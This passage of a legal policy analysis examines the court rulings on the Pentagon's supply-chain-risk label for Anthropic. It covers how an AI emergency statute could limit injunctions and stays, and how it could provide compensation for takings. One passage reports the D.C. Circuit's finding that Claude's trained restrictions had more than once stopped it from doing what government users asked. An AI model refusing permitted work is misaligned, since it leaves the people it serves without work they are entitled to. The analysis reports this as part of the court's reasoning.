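The required findings also failed. Hegseth had written that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, but nothing in the file discussed any. Section 3252 requires the secretary to tell congressional committees which measures the department considered, but his six identical letters left that out. The Pentagon's rules called for a risk assessment by the undersecretary for intelligence, not Michael. The government called these errors harmless, but Lin disagreed because better information might have changed the secretary's mind.

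Lin also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk Anthropic posed had grown partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press," and Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "virtue-signaling" in his announcement. The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the contract term quietly. She did not believe this. The Pentagon had accepted the same restrictions for two years, and it first mentioned a supply-chain risk after the dispute became public. On March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the determination, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

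On due process, Lin held that the label damaged Anthropic's reputation and took away its right to compete for federal work. The government therefore had to give the company notice and a hearing first unless it could show real urgency, which it had not shown. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about a company that the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company." She thought a hearing would have been useful because Anthropic could have corrected the Pentagon's mistake about the AI company's access to deployed models.

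Hegseth's ban on contractors was the easiest part of the case because the government admitted that no statute authorized it. The government's lawyers had also told the court that contractors could keep using Claude for customers other than the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. An agency that announces more than its statute allows may have to back down in court, but the announcement may already have scared off customers. More than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic, worried about the government's actions.

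### The D.C. Circuit's judgment

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA exclusion 2–1. Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude posed a risk the statute covers. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also recently disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation, which left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed.

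This reasoning depends on a broad reading of "supply chain risk." CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant it. Neither word, read this way, requires secrecy or a bad motive, and the court asked "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The company's open restrictions could therefore qualify.

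Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on this point alone. She concluded from the statute's text and legislative history that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who subvert technology through deception. She warned that under the majority's definition, any contractor able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon considers unreasonable becomes a certain threat, not just a risk. She did not reach the First Amendment claim because, in her view, the statute did not authorize the exclusion.

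The statutory question is close. Congress wrote "adversary" in section 3252 and "any person" in FASCSA seven years later, which suggests it wanted the newer law to reach further. But "any person" only describes who can pose a risk, not what that person must do. A court could read "otherwise manipulate" in light of the items listed before it, as in the eviction case. "Sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" both imply ill will, though "extract data," also on the list, does not clearly imply it. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the legislative history favors Henderson's view over the majority's dictionary definitions.

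The majority rejected the retaliation claim (reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). Katsas accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion seriously harmed the company, but found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. The Pentagon had tolerated the advocacy throughout 2024 and 2025 and had awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million. It kept negotiating after Amodei published an essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons, and acted only when the talks failed. Katsas thought that Hegseth's announcement, though heated, was mainly about Anthropic's refusal to accept the contract term.

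The majority rejected the due-process claim because it found that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and its reasons, then given it a fair chance to object. Anthropic (2026), however, stated in its brief that it received a notice on March 4 but did not receive the determination itself until March 19, ten days after it sued. The Pentagon's timetable also raises a question about how urgent the exclusion was. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that officials had up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The government could answer that replacing software takes time even in an emergency, and that it needed to stop new dependence on Claude immediately.

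The parties would have had less to dispute if the Pentagon had delivered its full reasons with the notice. An AI statute should require an agency that skips an advance hearing to state, in one or two sentences, what harm might occur during the days a hearing would take.

### The objection that the power is now too broad

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, argues that the ruling turned a protection against malicious foreign spying into a way to pressure suppliers. CCIA worries that ordinary license terms could now get a company excluded. Most software comes with limits on its use, so a supplier can't easily tell which ones an agency will treat as a security risk.

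The danger is real, but the statute limits what an agency can do. The agency must find that the exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would work, and it can exclude the supplier only from its own purchases and its contractors' work on them. How much these limits protect a company depends on how closely a court checks the findings. Lin looked for evidence behind them, while the D.C. Circuit emphasized the deference it owes on national security.

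The majority's approach to motive is useful for an AI emergency statute. A model that can break into a power grid is dangerous even if its developer means no harm, and an agency should not have to prove intent before it acts. Congress can avoid CCIA's problem with a separate sentence: "A developer's public statements, or its refusal of a contract term, are not by themselves grounds for an order." The agency could still act on what the model does, even if the developer had criticized the government.

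### Where the cases stand

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also cites the conflict with Lin's decision. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. On November 20, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

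The California judgment may not be final either. When Lin issued it, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. If both rulings stand, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain under FASCSA, but other agencies could buy from Anthropic again and military contractors could use Claude for their other business.

### What the split does and does not prove

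These results give a government lawyer only thin evidence that Congress should send every AI challenge to the D.C. Circuit. Both courts could be right about their own statutes, because "adversary" and "subvert" in section 3252 are narrower than "any person" and "manipulate" in FASCSA. Lin did not have to interpret FASCSA, and the D.C. Circuit was not reviewing the section 3252 label.

The courts also reviewed different actions. Lin reviewed a government-wide ban and a boycott by contractors, and she treated their breadth as a sign that the government wanted to punish Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, which is easier to explain as a purchasing decision.

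The speech rulings are harder to reconcile, because the same First Amendment applies under both statutes and both courts considered Hegseth's announcement and the failed negotiations. The judges disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. In Lin's view, the department objected only after public criticism. Katsas thought it had tolerated the criticism until it lost a contract term. The judges also treated the opacity of AI differently. At the May argument, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" and Katsas worried that it was unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lin reasoned that because every AI model is opaque, opacity could not justify singling out Anthropic.

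The particular judges may therefore have mattered as much as the forum clause. President Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, and President Biden appointed Lin. But Henderson, appointed by President George H. W. Bush, sat on the same panel as Katsas and Rao and would have ruled for Anthropic. A forum clause lets Congress choose the court but not which of its judges will hear a case.

Even if the D.C. Circuit's ruling survives, it would give the sample order only limited support. Katsas reasoned that the First Amendment did not require the Pentagon to continue a contract it considered dangerous. A developer under the sample order would be asking the government for permission to serve its other customers, not asking it to buy anything. Lin drew this distinction when she refused to apply the more lenient test that courts use when the government acts as an employer or a buyer.

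FASCSA's forum clause kept the challenge to the FASCSA exclusion in one court, the D.C. Circuit, but that court was no faster. It took 200 days to reach a final decision, while Lin took 171, although going straight to the D.C. Circuit skipped one level of appeal. More importantly, the clause could not prevent a second case, because it applies only to actions under FASCSA. Even without section 3252, Anthropic could have challenged the president's directive and the ban on contractors in a trial court.

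An AI emergency statute would have the same gap if the secretary suspended a model under it while the Commerce Department restricted the same model under export controls. Congress could close most of the gap by adding this sentence: "Notwithstanding any other law, the same court shall hear any challenge to another federal restriction on the same model that rests on substantially the same facts." The government could still use both laws, but it would have to defend them in the same court.

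## Limits on injunctions and stays

In any court, the first ruling on a challenge to the sample order will probably be about interim relief, and it may be the only ruling the developer gets. If a judge signed a temporary restraining order on day two and extended it once for 14 days, it would last until the sample order expired, so the model would be offline for only two days. If the judge refuses, the model will probably stay offline for the full 30 days. Congress can set rules for interim relief, as it has in cases about strikes, prisons, immigration and bank rescues. The less recourse a rule leaves the developer, the more likely a court is to interpret it narrowly or strike it down.

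### What a judge weighs

Trial judges apply the test from the spinning mill's case when deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction, which forbids officials to enforce a measure. They consider whether the challenger is likely to succeed, whether it would suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, the balance of harms and the public interest. Appeals courts use nearly the same test for stays, which suspend the measure itself.

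For the sample order, the judge would have to use a file of a few pages to predict who will win. Irreparable harm is easier to show. Lost revenue usually doesn't count, because a plaintiff can recover it later as damages. But the government's immunity often rules out damages, so some courts treat the loss as irreparable. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), the Supreme Court required that the harm be likely, not just possible. A developer whose model is already offline could meet that standard.

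The balance of harms and the public interest favor the government. The Court treats the two as a single question when the government is the opposing party (*Nken v. Holder*, 2009). In *Winter*, environmental groups had won limits on the Navy's sonar training off California because the noise could injure whales. The Court lifted the limits it was asked to review because the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed even a proven injury to the animals. A judge can also refuse relief on this ground without predicting who will win, as the D.C. Circuit did in Anthropic's case in April 2026.

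The Supreme Court's more recent decision in *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025) helps the government further. The majority repeated an earlier statement that a state suffers irreparable injury whenever a court stops it from carrying out its statutes. Lower courts have since cited that sentence when they refused or narrowed injunctions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026).

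A government that loses can ask an appeals court and then the Supreme Court to suspend the injunction. The justices ask whether four of them would probably agree to hear the case, whether a majority might well reverse, and whether the applicant would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. In a separate opinion in *CASA*, Justice Kavanaugh called the weeks before the justices act "the interim before the interim." The second interim is the longer period, often years, in which the Supreme Court's own interim ruling on a major policy applies. The sample order could expire before the justices acted.

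Congress can limit the effect of a stay by providing that days on which a court suspends an order do not count toward the order's 30-day limit. If a judge suspended the sample order on day six and the government won its appeal two weeks later, the agency would still have 24 days left. But the model would have been available in the meantime, so the provision helps only if the danger comes from continued use.

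### The default rule

If an AI statute doesn't mention injunctions, courts keep all their usual powers. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Weinberger v. Romero-Barcelo* (1982). The Navy used Vieques, an island off Puerto Rico, for target practice, and some of its bombs fell into the sea. A trial judge found that this broke the federal water-pollution law because the Navy had no permit. But the bombs had not harmed the water, so he ordered the Navy to apply for a permit and let the training continue. An appeals court held that the law required him to stop the training.

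The Supreme Court sided with the trial judge. Congress may control how courts use injunctions, but a statute restricts the courts' power only if it does so "in so many words, or by a necessary and inescapable inference." The Court contrasted the water law with the Endangered Species Act, which had required judges to stop a nearly finished dam in Tennessee to save a small fish, the snail darter.

The presumption that protected a judge's power to refuse an injunction in the Vieques case also protects the power to grant interim relief. In *Scripps-Howard Radio v. FCC* (1942), Congress had expressly let courts suspend some orders of the Federal Communications Commission but had not mentioned orders on broadcasting licenses. The Supreme Court held that an appeals court could suspend those too. A clause providing only that AI orders "take effect immediately" would therefore not prevent a judge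 from suspending one.

Even an express limit may cover less than its drafters expected. *Nken* concerned a law under which no court may "enjoin" a deportation unless the person shows by clear and convincing evidence that it is unlawful. The Court held that this standard did not apply to a stay of the deportation order. An AI statute that limits interim relief should name injunctions, restraining orders, stays, and orders under the APA that postpone agency action.

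### Required findings and expiry dates

In the early twentieth century, employers often needed only written statements to win federal injunctions against strikes. The Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932 bars injunctions against a list of activities, including peaceful strikes. Before enjoining anything else in a labor dispute, a judge must hear witnesses in open court and allow cross-examination. The judge must also find, among other things, that the employer faces substantial and irreparable injury to its property, that refusing the injunction would hurt the employer more than granting it would hurt the workers, and that the police are unable or unwilling to protect the property.

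The Supreme Court enforced these requirements in *Lauf v. E. G. Shinner & Co.* (1938), reversing an injunction that a Milwaukee meat-market company had won against a union, because the trial judge had not made the required findings. An employer can still get an injunction if the evidence supports those findings, or a restraining order of up to five days without notice to the union. The Court later added an exception in *Boys Markets v. Retail Clerks Union* (1970), letting a judge stop a supermarket strike that broke the union's agreement to arbitrate, although the act's text seemed to forbid this.

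An AI statute could allow a judge to suspend an order only after finding that the developer will probably win and that a narrower restriction would not be enough to protect its rights. The required findings have to be ones that a judge could make. No developer could prove that its model poses no risk to anyone, so a court would probably treat a rule requiring that proof as a disguised ban on suspending orders.

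Congress can also set a time limit on interim relief. Under the Prison Litigation Reform Act of 1996, a preliminary injunction about prison conditions expires after 90 days unless the judge makes detailed findings and turns it into a final order. Prisoners can get around this limit by asking for a new injunction. In *Mayweathers v. Newland* (2001), the Ninth Circuit let a trial judge replace an expired injunction that protected Muslim prisoners who attended Friday services during working hours.

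The same act automatically suspends a long-standing court order soon after a prison asks to end it, unless the judge rules first. The Supreme Court upheld that provision in *Miller v. French* (2000). According to Justia's *Congressional Limitation of the Injunctive Power*, the Court reasoned that Congress had set new standards for future relief and had not overturned a final judgment.

The 90 days would have to shrink to perhaps seven for an AI order. A judge could then put the model back online for a week based on the written filings, but would need to hear evidence to keep it online longer.

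### Relief for people who did not sue

A section of the immigration laws, 8 U.S.C. 1252(f)(1), bars every court except the Supreme Court from acting to "enjoin or restrain the operation of" certain rules on detention and deportation, except as applied to an individual already in deportation proceedings. In the two cases decided together in *Garland v. Aleman Gonzalez* (2022), trial judges had ordered bond hearings for whole classes of people detained for about six months or more. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that the judges had no power to grant these class-wide injunctions. Justice Sotomayor wrote in dissent that many vulnerable people would lose any meaningful chance to protect their rights.

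Under 8 U.S.C. § 1252(f)(1), people in detention can still seek an injunction for themselves. Courts can also still hear the underlying dispute, because the Supreme Court held in *Biden v. Texas* (2022) that the section removes one remedy but not the power to decide a case. The Court has not settled whether a trial judge may instead declare a policy unlawful for a whole class.

*CASA* put a similar limit on all federal courts. Three trial judges had blocked President Trump's birthright citizenship order nationwide, even for people who had not sued. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that such universal injunctions probably exceed the powers Congress gave federal courts in 1789. A judge may still give the plaintiffs complete relief, even if others also benefit. Justice Barrett gave the example of a neighbor who plays loud music at night. An order to turn it down protects the whole street, even if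 only one resident sued.

Broad orders have become less frequent since *CASA* but have not disappeared. The Congressional Research Service counted 34 cases with nationwide injunctions in the five months before the ruling and 16 in the year after it. Of the first 34 injunctions, 14 were still in force a year later. Judges can still protect a nationwide class, and the Supreme Court expressly left open whether they can cancel an agency's action for everyone under the Administrative Procedure Act, a remedy called vacatur. That question was already in dispute before *CASA*, as the Congressional Research Service's *"Set Aside" and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* explains.

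None of this would help the government much with the sample order. The order applies to only one developer, and an injunction protecting that developer alone would return the model to all of its users. *CASA* matters more if a customer sues. If Legion LegalTech had won its case over the June 2026 export controls, a judge could have ordered the government to let Anthropic serve Legion and left the controls in place for everyone else.

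A statutory ban on relief for people who did not sue would add little when the challenge is to an order against one company. It would add more for general rules, such as the agency's definition of a covered model, because it could also rule out class-wide injunctions and vacatur. The clause should state that a court may still cancel an order for the company subject to it. Otherwise, the government could argue that the company has no remedy.

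### Bans on restraining officials

In September 2008, the Treasury asked Congress for power to buy $700 billion of troubled assets from banks. The first draft ruled out any review by the courts, an omission that the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Illegal Takeover of Chrysler* later cited as a constitutional defect. Congress wrote a compromise into section 119 of the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act, which FindLaw reprints:

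- Courts may set aside the treasury secretary's final actions if they are arbitrary or unlawful.
- No court may issue an injunction or other equitable relief against the main rescue measures, "other than to remedy a violation of the Constitution."
- A court must rule on a request for a temporary restraining order within three days.
- Any injunction against those measures is automatically on hold. The hold ends unless the secretary asks a higher court for a stay within three days.

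An AI statute that copied this section would have two problems. The higher court has no deadline, so the secretary could file on time and then keep an injunction on hold until that court acted. The section also lets courts "set aside" unlawful actions but forbids "equitable relief," and a developer and the government would disagree about whether setting aside an order mid-case is equitable relief.

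The best-known lawsuit over the rescue money was more a test of how quickly courts could act than of section 119. Chrysler filed for bankruptcy on April 30, 2009, and planned to sell its business to a new company run with the Italian carmaker Fiat and financed largely by the Treasury. Three Indiana funds, two of them pension funds, held about $42 million of Chrysler's $6.9 billion in senior debt. They argued that Congress had provided the money for financial institutions, not carmakers. The bankruptcy judge approved the sale and found that Chrysler was losing about $100 million a day, according to the Solicitor General's *Memorandum for the United States in Opposition* (2009).

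The Second Circuit stayed the sale on June 2, then heard argument and approved the sale on June 5. The Supreme Court also stayed the sale briefly but declined to extend the stay. The sale closed on June 10, eight days after the first stay and five days before Fiat could have walked away. Two months after the Second Circuit approved the sale, Chief Judge Jacobs (2009) explained in *In re Chrysler LLC* that the funds had no standing to challenge the use of the rescue money. The justices later vacated the Second Circuit's judgment and ordered that court to dismiss the appeal as moot, so the refusal to extend the stay permanently settled the dispute.

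Another law from 2008 protects the federal agency that oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Under 12 U.S.C. 4617(f), no court may "restrain or affect" the agency's powers when it runs a failing company as conservator. In 2012 the agency agreed to pay nearly all of the two companies' profits to the Treasury, and shareholders sued. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the ban barred their claim that the agency had violated its own statute. The ban does not apply when the agency exceeds its powers, but the Court found that the deal was within them because Congress had let the conservator act in the agency's own interests, and so in the public's.

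The Court let the shareholders' constitutional claim proceed and held that Congress had unlawfully protected the agency's director from dismissal by the president. It did not cancel the deal on that ground, and left the lower courts to decide whether the protection had harmed the shareholders.

A clause like this would protect AI orders less than it protected the mortgage agency. A carefully drafted AI statute authorizes a short list of measures and sets a specific trigger, so a developer could often argue that an order fell outside these limits. The judge would then have to interpret the statute before deciding whether the ban applied. The ban would mostly stop claims that the secretary had the power but used it unreasonably. Those claims depend most on technical evidence, so a hurried judge is most likely to get them wrong.

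### How far Congress can go

Supreme Court precedent gives some support to barring interim relief altogether. Justia lists limits on injunctions going back to 1789, including bans on enjoining tax collection and most state court cases, and reports that the Court has upheld all of them. The Court also accepted the wartime ban on suspending price controls. Some current banking laws are nearly as strict. Under *12 USC 4623*, a court reviewing certain actions against a badly undercapitalized mortgage company may not "stay, enjoin, or otherwise delay" them.

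Most of these laws leave people a useful remedy later. A taxpayer who can't stop the collection of a tax can pay it and sue for a refund. When no such remedy exists, the Court becomes less willing to apply the ban. In *South Carolina v. Regan* (1984), the state wanted to challenge a federal tax on the interest from some of its bonds. The bondholders owed the tax, so the state couldn't sue for a refund. The Court let the suit proceed because Congress had given the state no other way to raise the claim.

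A developer under the sample order would be in a similar position. If no court could suspend the order and a final ruling took 200 days, the developer would win only a declaration that a shutdown six months earlier had been unlawful. A right to compensation for an unlawful order would make a ban on interim relief easier to defend, but money would be a poor remedy if, for example, officials had silenced a company before an election.

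Judges could avoid a total ban on injunctions and stays in several ways. They could hold that "injunction" does not include a stay, or that an order beyond the secretary's powers is not an order "under this Act." They could also exempt constitutional claims, as the Supreme Court did in *Webster v. Doe*. If the text ruled out all these readings, the court would have to decide whether Congress can leave a constitutional violation without any effective remedy, a question the government should not want to litigate during an emergency.

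According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Power over Court Decisions*, Congress may not tell a court how to rule in a particular case or how existing law applies to particular facts. A clause requiring judges to assume that every AI order outweighs any harm to the developer would come close to doing that. *The False Promise of Jurisdiction Stripping* (Epps and Trammell, 2023) argues that taking cases away from federal courts is unlikely to work in practice, whatever the Constitution allows.

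If a court struck down the ban, a judge could again suspend the order under the ordinary four-part test, with no deadline, required finding or expiry date. A drafter who insists on a ban should at least include those milder limits as a fallback.

The table ranks the designs from mild to severe. The estimates are judgments based on cases about strikes, prisons, taxes and banks, because no court has considered such a limit for an AI order.

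| Limit | What the developer can still get within 30 days | Would it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Court must rule within three days | Any interim relief | Almost certainly |
| No relief for people who did not sue | Full relief for itself | Almost certainly |
| Required findings | Relief, if the evidence supports the findings | Very likely |
| Interim relief expires after seven days unless the judge renews it | Relief one week at a time | Very likely |
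| Any injunction is on hold for three days | Relief after a short delay | Likely |
| No restraint on orders within the secretary's powers | Relief if the order exceeds the statute or violates the Constitution | Probably |
| No interim relief except for constitutional violations | Relief on constitutional claims only | Probably, if a final ruling comes quickly or the developer can recover its losses |
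| No interim relief, but a final ruling within ten days | A final ruling while it still matters | Uncertain |
| No interim relief and no deadline for a final ruling | Nothing useful | Probably not as written |

### Abuse, delay and a deadline

Civil-liberties critics object that these limits apply during a crisis, when officials are most likely to misuse emergency powers. Critics made this argument against the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act of 2010, a Senate bill that opponents called an internet "kill switch." It would have let the president declare a cyber emergency and impose measures on privately owned networks and other critical systems. A revised version barred courts from reviewing the government's decision about which systems the bill covered.

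Berin Szoka of TechFreedom, a free-market think tank, said that no definition of critical infrastructure, however tight, would prevent abuse without "meaningful judicial review." If courts could not review what counted as critical infrastructure, he argued, the rule of law would disappear as soon as a major crisis began. Congress never passed the bill.

Szoka was criticizing a bar on judicial review, which is harsher than a limit on injunctions. But when an order lasts only 30 days, a limit on injunctions can leave a developer with about as little protection, because the order may expire before a court rules. One federal judge found that Pentagon officials had used a security power to punish Anthropic for its speech, so the worry is more than theoretical.

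The case for limits is that an injunction can allow irreversible harm before the judge reaches a final decision. If attackers are using a model to break into power grids, a few more days of access may be enough for them to cause a blackout, which a later ruling for the government can't undo. A private plaintiff normally posts a bond to cover the other side's losses if the injunction turns out to be a mistake. In the Vieques case, the Supreme Court repeated that a judge may refuse temporary relief when an injunction would harm the public interest in a way that no bond could compensate for.

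That argument justifies keeping the order in force for a few days, but not for the whole month. A fair compromise would let the order bind immediately and require a fast decision:

> The court shall rule on a request to suspend an order within three days, and the order stays in force until then. A suspension takes effect 48 hours after the ruling. A higher court may postpone the suspension once, for no more than five days, while it considers an appeal. Days of suspension do not count toward the length of the order.

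If the developer filed on day one and won on day four, its model would be back online by day six, or by day 11 if a higher court used its full five days. A higher court that thought the ruling was wrong could still reverse it within that time. The clause also applies to constitutional claims, but it should raise much less doubt than a ban because it only delays relief.

The statute also needs a rule for a court that misses the deadline. The 2010 law on failing financial firms gives a judge 24 hours to rule on a government takeover, and if the judge doesn't, the liquidation begins automatically. The law, codified in Title 12 of the U.S. Code, also forbids any stay while the firm appeals. Upholding an AI order by default would be hard to defend, because the developer would lose its only timely hearing through no fault of its own. If the order lapsed instead, a dangerous model could go back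 online because a judge was ill. It would be better for the chief judge to reassign the request to a judge who can decide it within a day.

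## Compensation written into the statute

A limit on injunctions is easier to defend if the developer can recover its losses later. Congress can guarantee that recovery with a payment clause. The clause gives the government an answer to the claim that an emergency order is a taking, and it weakens the developer's case for suspending the order before a final ruling.

### What the clause does in court

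The Fifth Amendment requires payment for a taking but does not forbid one, so courts rarely block a taking when the owner can get compensation afterward. In the 1970s Congress reorganized several bankrupt northeastern railroads into what became Conrail, and creditors objected that the plan would use up their property without full payment. The Supreme Court upheld the plan in the *Regional Rail Reorganization Act Cases* (1974) because the creditors could sue for any shortfall under the Tucker Act.

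In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), Monsanto, a pesticide maker, had won an injunction against a law that let the Environmental Protection Agency use and disclose its trade secrets. The Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets are property, which matters for model weights, but it lifted the injunction because Monsanto could seek compensation. In *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), the Court let a Pennsylvania landowner sue directly in federal court over a rule that opened her family graveyard to the public. The Court added that judges have no reason to enjoin a taking while compensation is available.

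This reasoning defeats only a request to block the order as a taking. A developer can still seek an injunction by arguing that the secretary lacked the power to issue the order or ignored the evidence. To get interim relief on those claims, it has to show irreparable harm, and the payment clause helps the government there too. The D.C. Circuit counted Anthropic's lost revenue as irreparable only because the company had no way to recover it. With a payment clause, the government could argue that the developer will get its money back.

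The Tucker Act alone gives the government a weaker answer, because the developer would first have to prove a taking and might fail. A clause that pays whether or not the order is a taking removes that doubt. A discretionary power to pay, like the one in a proposed British amendment on AI shutdowns, would help less than a duty. Even with a duty, a small company might go bankrupt before the money arrived, and the permanent loss of customers is hard to value.

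### Whether stopping a model is a taking

No court has decided when the government must compensate owners for actions taken under an AI emergency statute. If the government seizes or occupies property, it almost always has to pay. If it only restricts how the owner uses the property, courts usually weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action.

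The sample order leaves the weights with the developer and lasts 30 days, so it looks like a restriction on use. The closest precedent favors the government. In 1942 the War Production Board closed nonessential gold mines so that miners would move to more useful work. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court held that the government owed the owners no compensation because it had never occupied or used the mines. The Court also held in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002) that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. An order to delete the weights, or to hand them to the government, would give the developer a much better claim to compensation.

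### Darby and the eviction ban

The developer may also want compensation for an order that a court has found unlawful. Many landlords had gone months without rent when the Supreme Court let them resume evictions in August 2021. A group of them had sued in the Court of Federal Claims that July, arguing that the federal eviction ban had taken their property. The court dismissed the case in 2022, reasoning that the government owes nothing for a taking its officials had no authority to carry out.

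In *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2024), the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the Court of Federal Claims, reversed that court by two votes to one. Judge Sharon Prost explained that "authorized" has a special meaning in takings law. The government can owe compensation for an unlawful act if its officials were acting within the normal scope of their duties, for example by carrying out a statute in good faith, unless Congress has explicitly prohibited the act.

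The eviction ban passed this test because preventing the spread of disease is a core function of the Centers for Disease Control, the agency's reading of its statute was wrong but reasonable, and Congress had extended the ban for a month. The Federal Circuit also pointed out that, under the government's argument, officials could occupy someone's property, fight the owner in court for months, and then refuse to pay because they had never had any right to be there.

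Judge Timothy Dyk dissented. *DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry's Moratorium Lawsuit Win* (Poist, 2025) summarizes his argument that only Congress can commit public money, so an owner's sole remedy against an unauthorized act is an injunction. Dyk warned that the government's liability could exceed $50 billion. The full court voted seven to three against rehearing the case in June 2025, and the government let its deadline for seeking Supreme Court review pass that November.

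The two sides then began to negotiate. In May, Casey (2026) reported in *Landlords who were barred from evicting tenants during COVID* that the landlords hoped for as much as $1.5 billion. By the end of August, almost six years after the ban began, the case had grown to 2,633 claims, according to Multifamily Dive. One of the landlords' lawyers expected the government to pay about $1 billion, far below the $26 billion that earlier complaints had sought.

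Under *Darby*, the government may still owe money for an AI order after a court cancels it. But because of the exception for explicit prohibitions, the clearer the limits in the statute, the more likely it is that an order breaking them falls outside *Darby*. In *United States v. North American Transportation & Trading Co.* (1920), an Army general had taken a company's property under a law that gave the power only to the secretary of war. The Supreme Court held that the government owed nothing for what the general did before the secretary approved it. Similarly, if an AI statute allows two renewals and the secretary signs a third, the developer might have no takings claim for the extra month. The payment clause should therefore cover orders that a court later holds unlawful.

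The second half of *Darby* helps AI developers less. The landlords argued only that the ban was a physical taking, because it forced them to house tenants they could otherwise have evicted. The Federal Circuit relied on *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), in which the Supreme Court required payment when California made farms admit union organizers. But a federal judge in Seattle dismissed a suit over state and city eviction bans on the ground that landlord-tenant rules generally are not physical takings, according to Law360's *Wash. Landlords' COVID-19 Eviction Moratorium Suit Tossed*. The sample order also differs from the ban in *Darby* because it keeps users away from the model instead of forcing the developer to admit them. *Darby* would be more useful to a developer that had to give government examiners access to its servers.

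*Darby* may also make injunctions harder to get. When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, the Supreme Court considered whether the owners' right to compensation made an injunction unnecessary. It ruled on the seizure anyway, partly because its earlier cases cast doubt on compensation for unlawful seizures and partly because the losses would be hard to measure. *Darby* weakens the first reason, and a statutory formula for compensation would weaken the second.

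### Designs Congress has used

If Congress says nothing about payment, the developer can sue for compensation under the Tucker Act. This requires no drafting, but it leaves the developer with years of litigation over an unsettled question. Congress could also block such a suit by accident, because the Tucker Act does not apply when Congress has created a separate remedy that replaces it. In the Federal Circuit's *Ligado Networks LLC v. United States* (2026), a wireless company said that the Defense Department had taken radio frequencies licensed to it. The court let the case continue because Ligado was not challenging any decision of the Federal Communications Commission, which had issued the license. In two earlier cases, the court had rejected companies' suits because they were really challenging the commission's decisions, which have a separate process for court review.

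An AI developer is at greater risk than Ligado was of losing its Tucker Act claim, because its loss comes directly from the order. If the statute sends "any challenge" to one court and doesn't mention money, the government could argue that the Tucker Act no longer applies. But if the government won that argument, a court could enjoin the order as a taking without any route to compensation. A sentence preserving Tucker Act claims avoids the problem.

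In a second design, the executive sets the amount. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications*, the president may close radio stations during a war or emergency or let the government use them, and owners get just compensation for government use. The president determines the sum and certifies it to Congress. An owner who thinks the sum is too low receives 75 percent and can sue for more.

Section 606(e) is an imperfect model for AI. It provides payment for "use or control" of a station but does not mention closing one, which is closer to what the sample order does. The owner also has to wait for Congress to appropriate the money. An atomic-energy provision in the U.S. Code is better on that point because the agency itself pays the 75 percent. The U.S. Code (2015) also has a formula for licensed power dams that the government takes over in an emergency. The owner receives a reasonable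 peacetime profit and the cost of restoring the property, which leaves less to dispute than the words "just compensation."

Congress can also replace ordinary liability with a capped fund. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited total liability for a nuclear accident to $560 million, funded at first by $60 million of private insurance and $500 million from the government. People living near two planned nuclear plants in North and South Carolina argued that the cap would deny them fair compensation after a large accident. In *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld the cap, noting that victims would not have to prove negligence after a major accident and that Congress had promised to consider further help if the money ran out.

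*Duke Power* would support a cap on what customers or victims of an AI accident can recover from a developer, but it gives much less support to a cap on what the government owes for a taking. In *Monongahela Navigation Co. v. United States* (1893), Congress had ordered the purchase of a lock and dam but excluded the value of the owner's right to charge tolls. The Court held that judges, not Congress, decide what compensation is just. A statute that creates a capped fund for AI orders therefore needs to let owners sue under the Tucker Act for any just compensation the fund doesn't cover.

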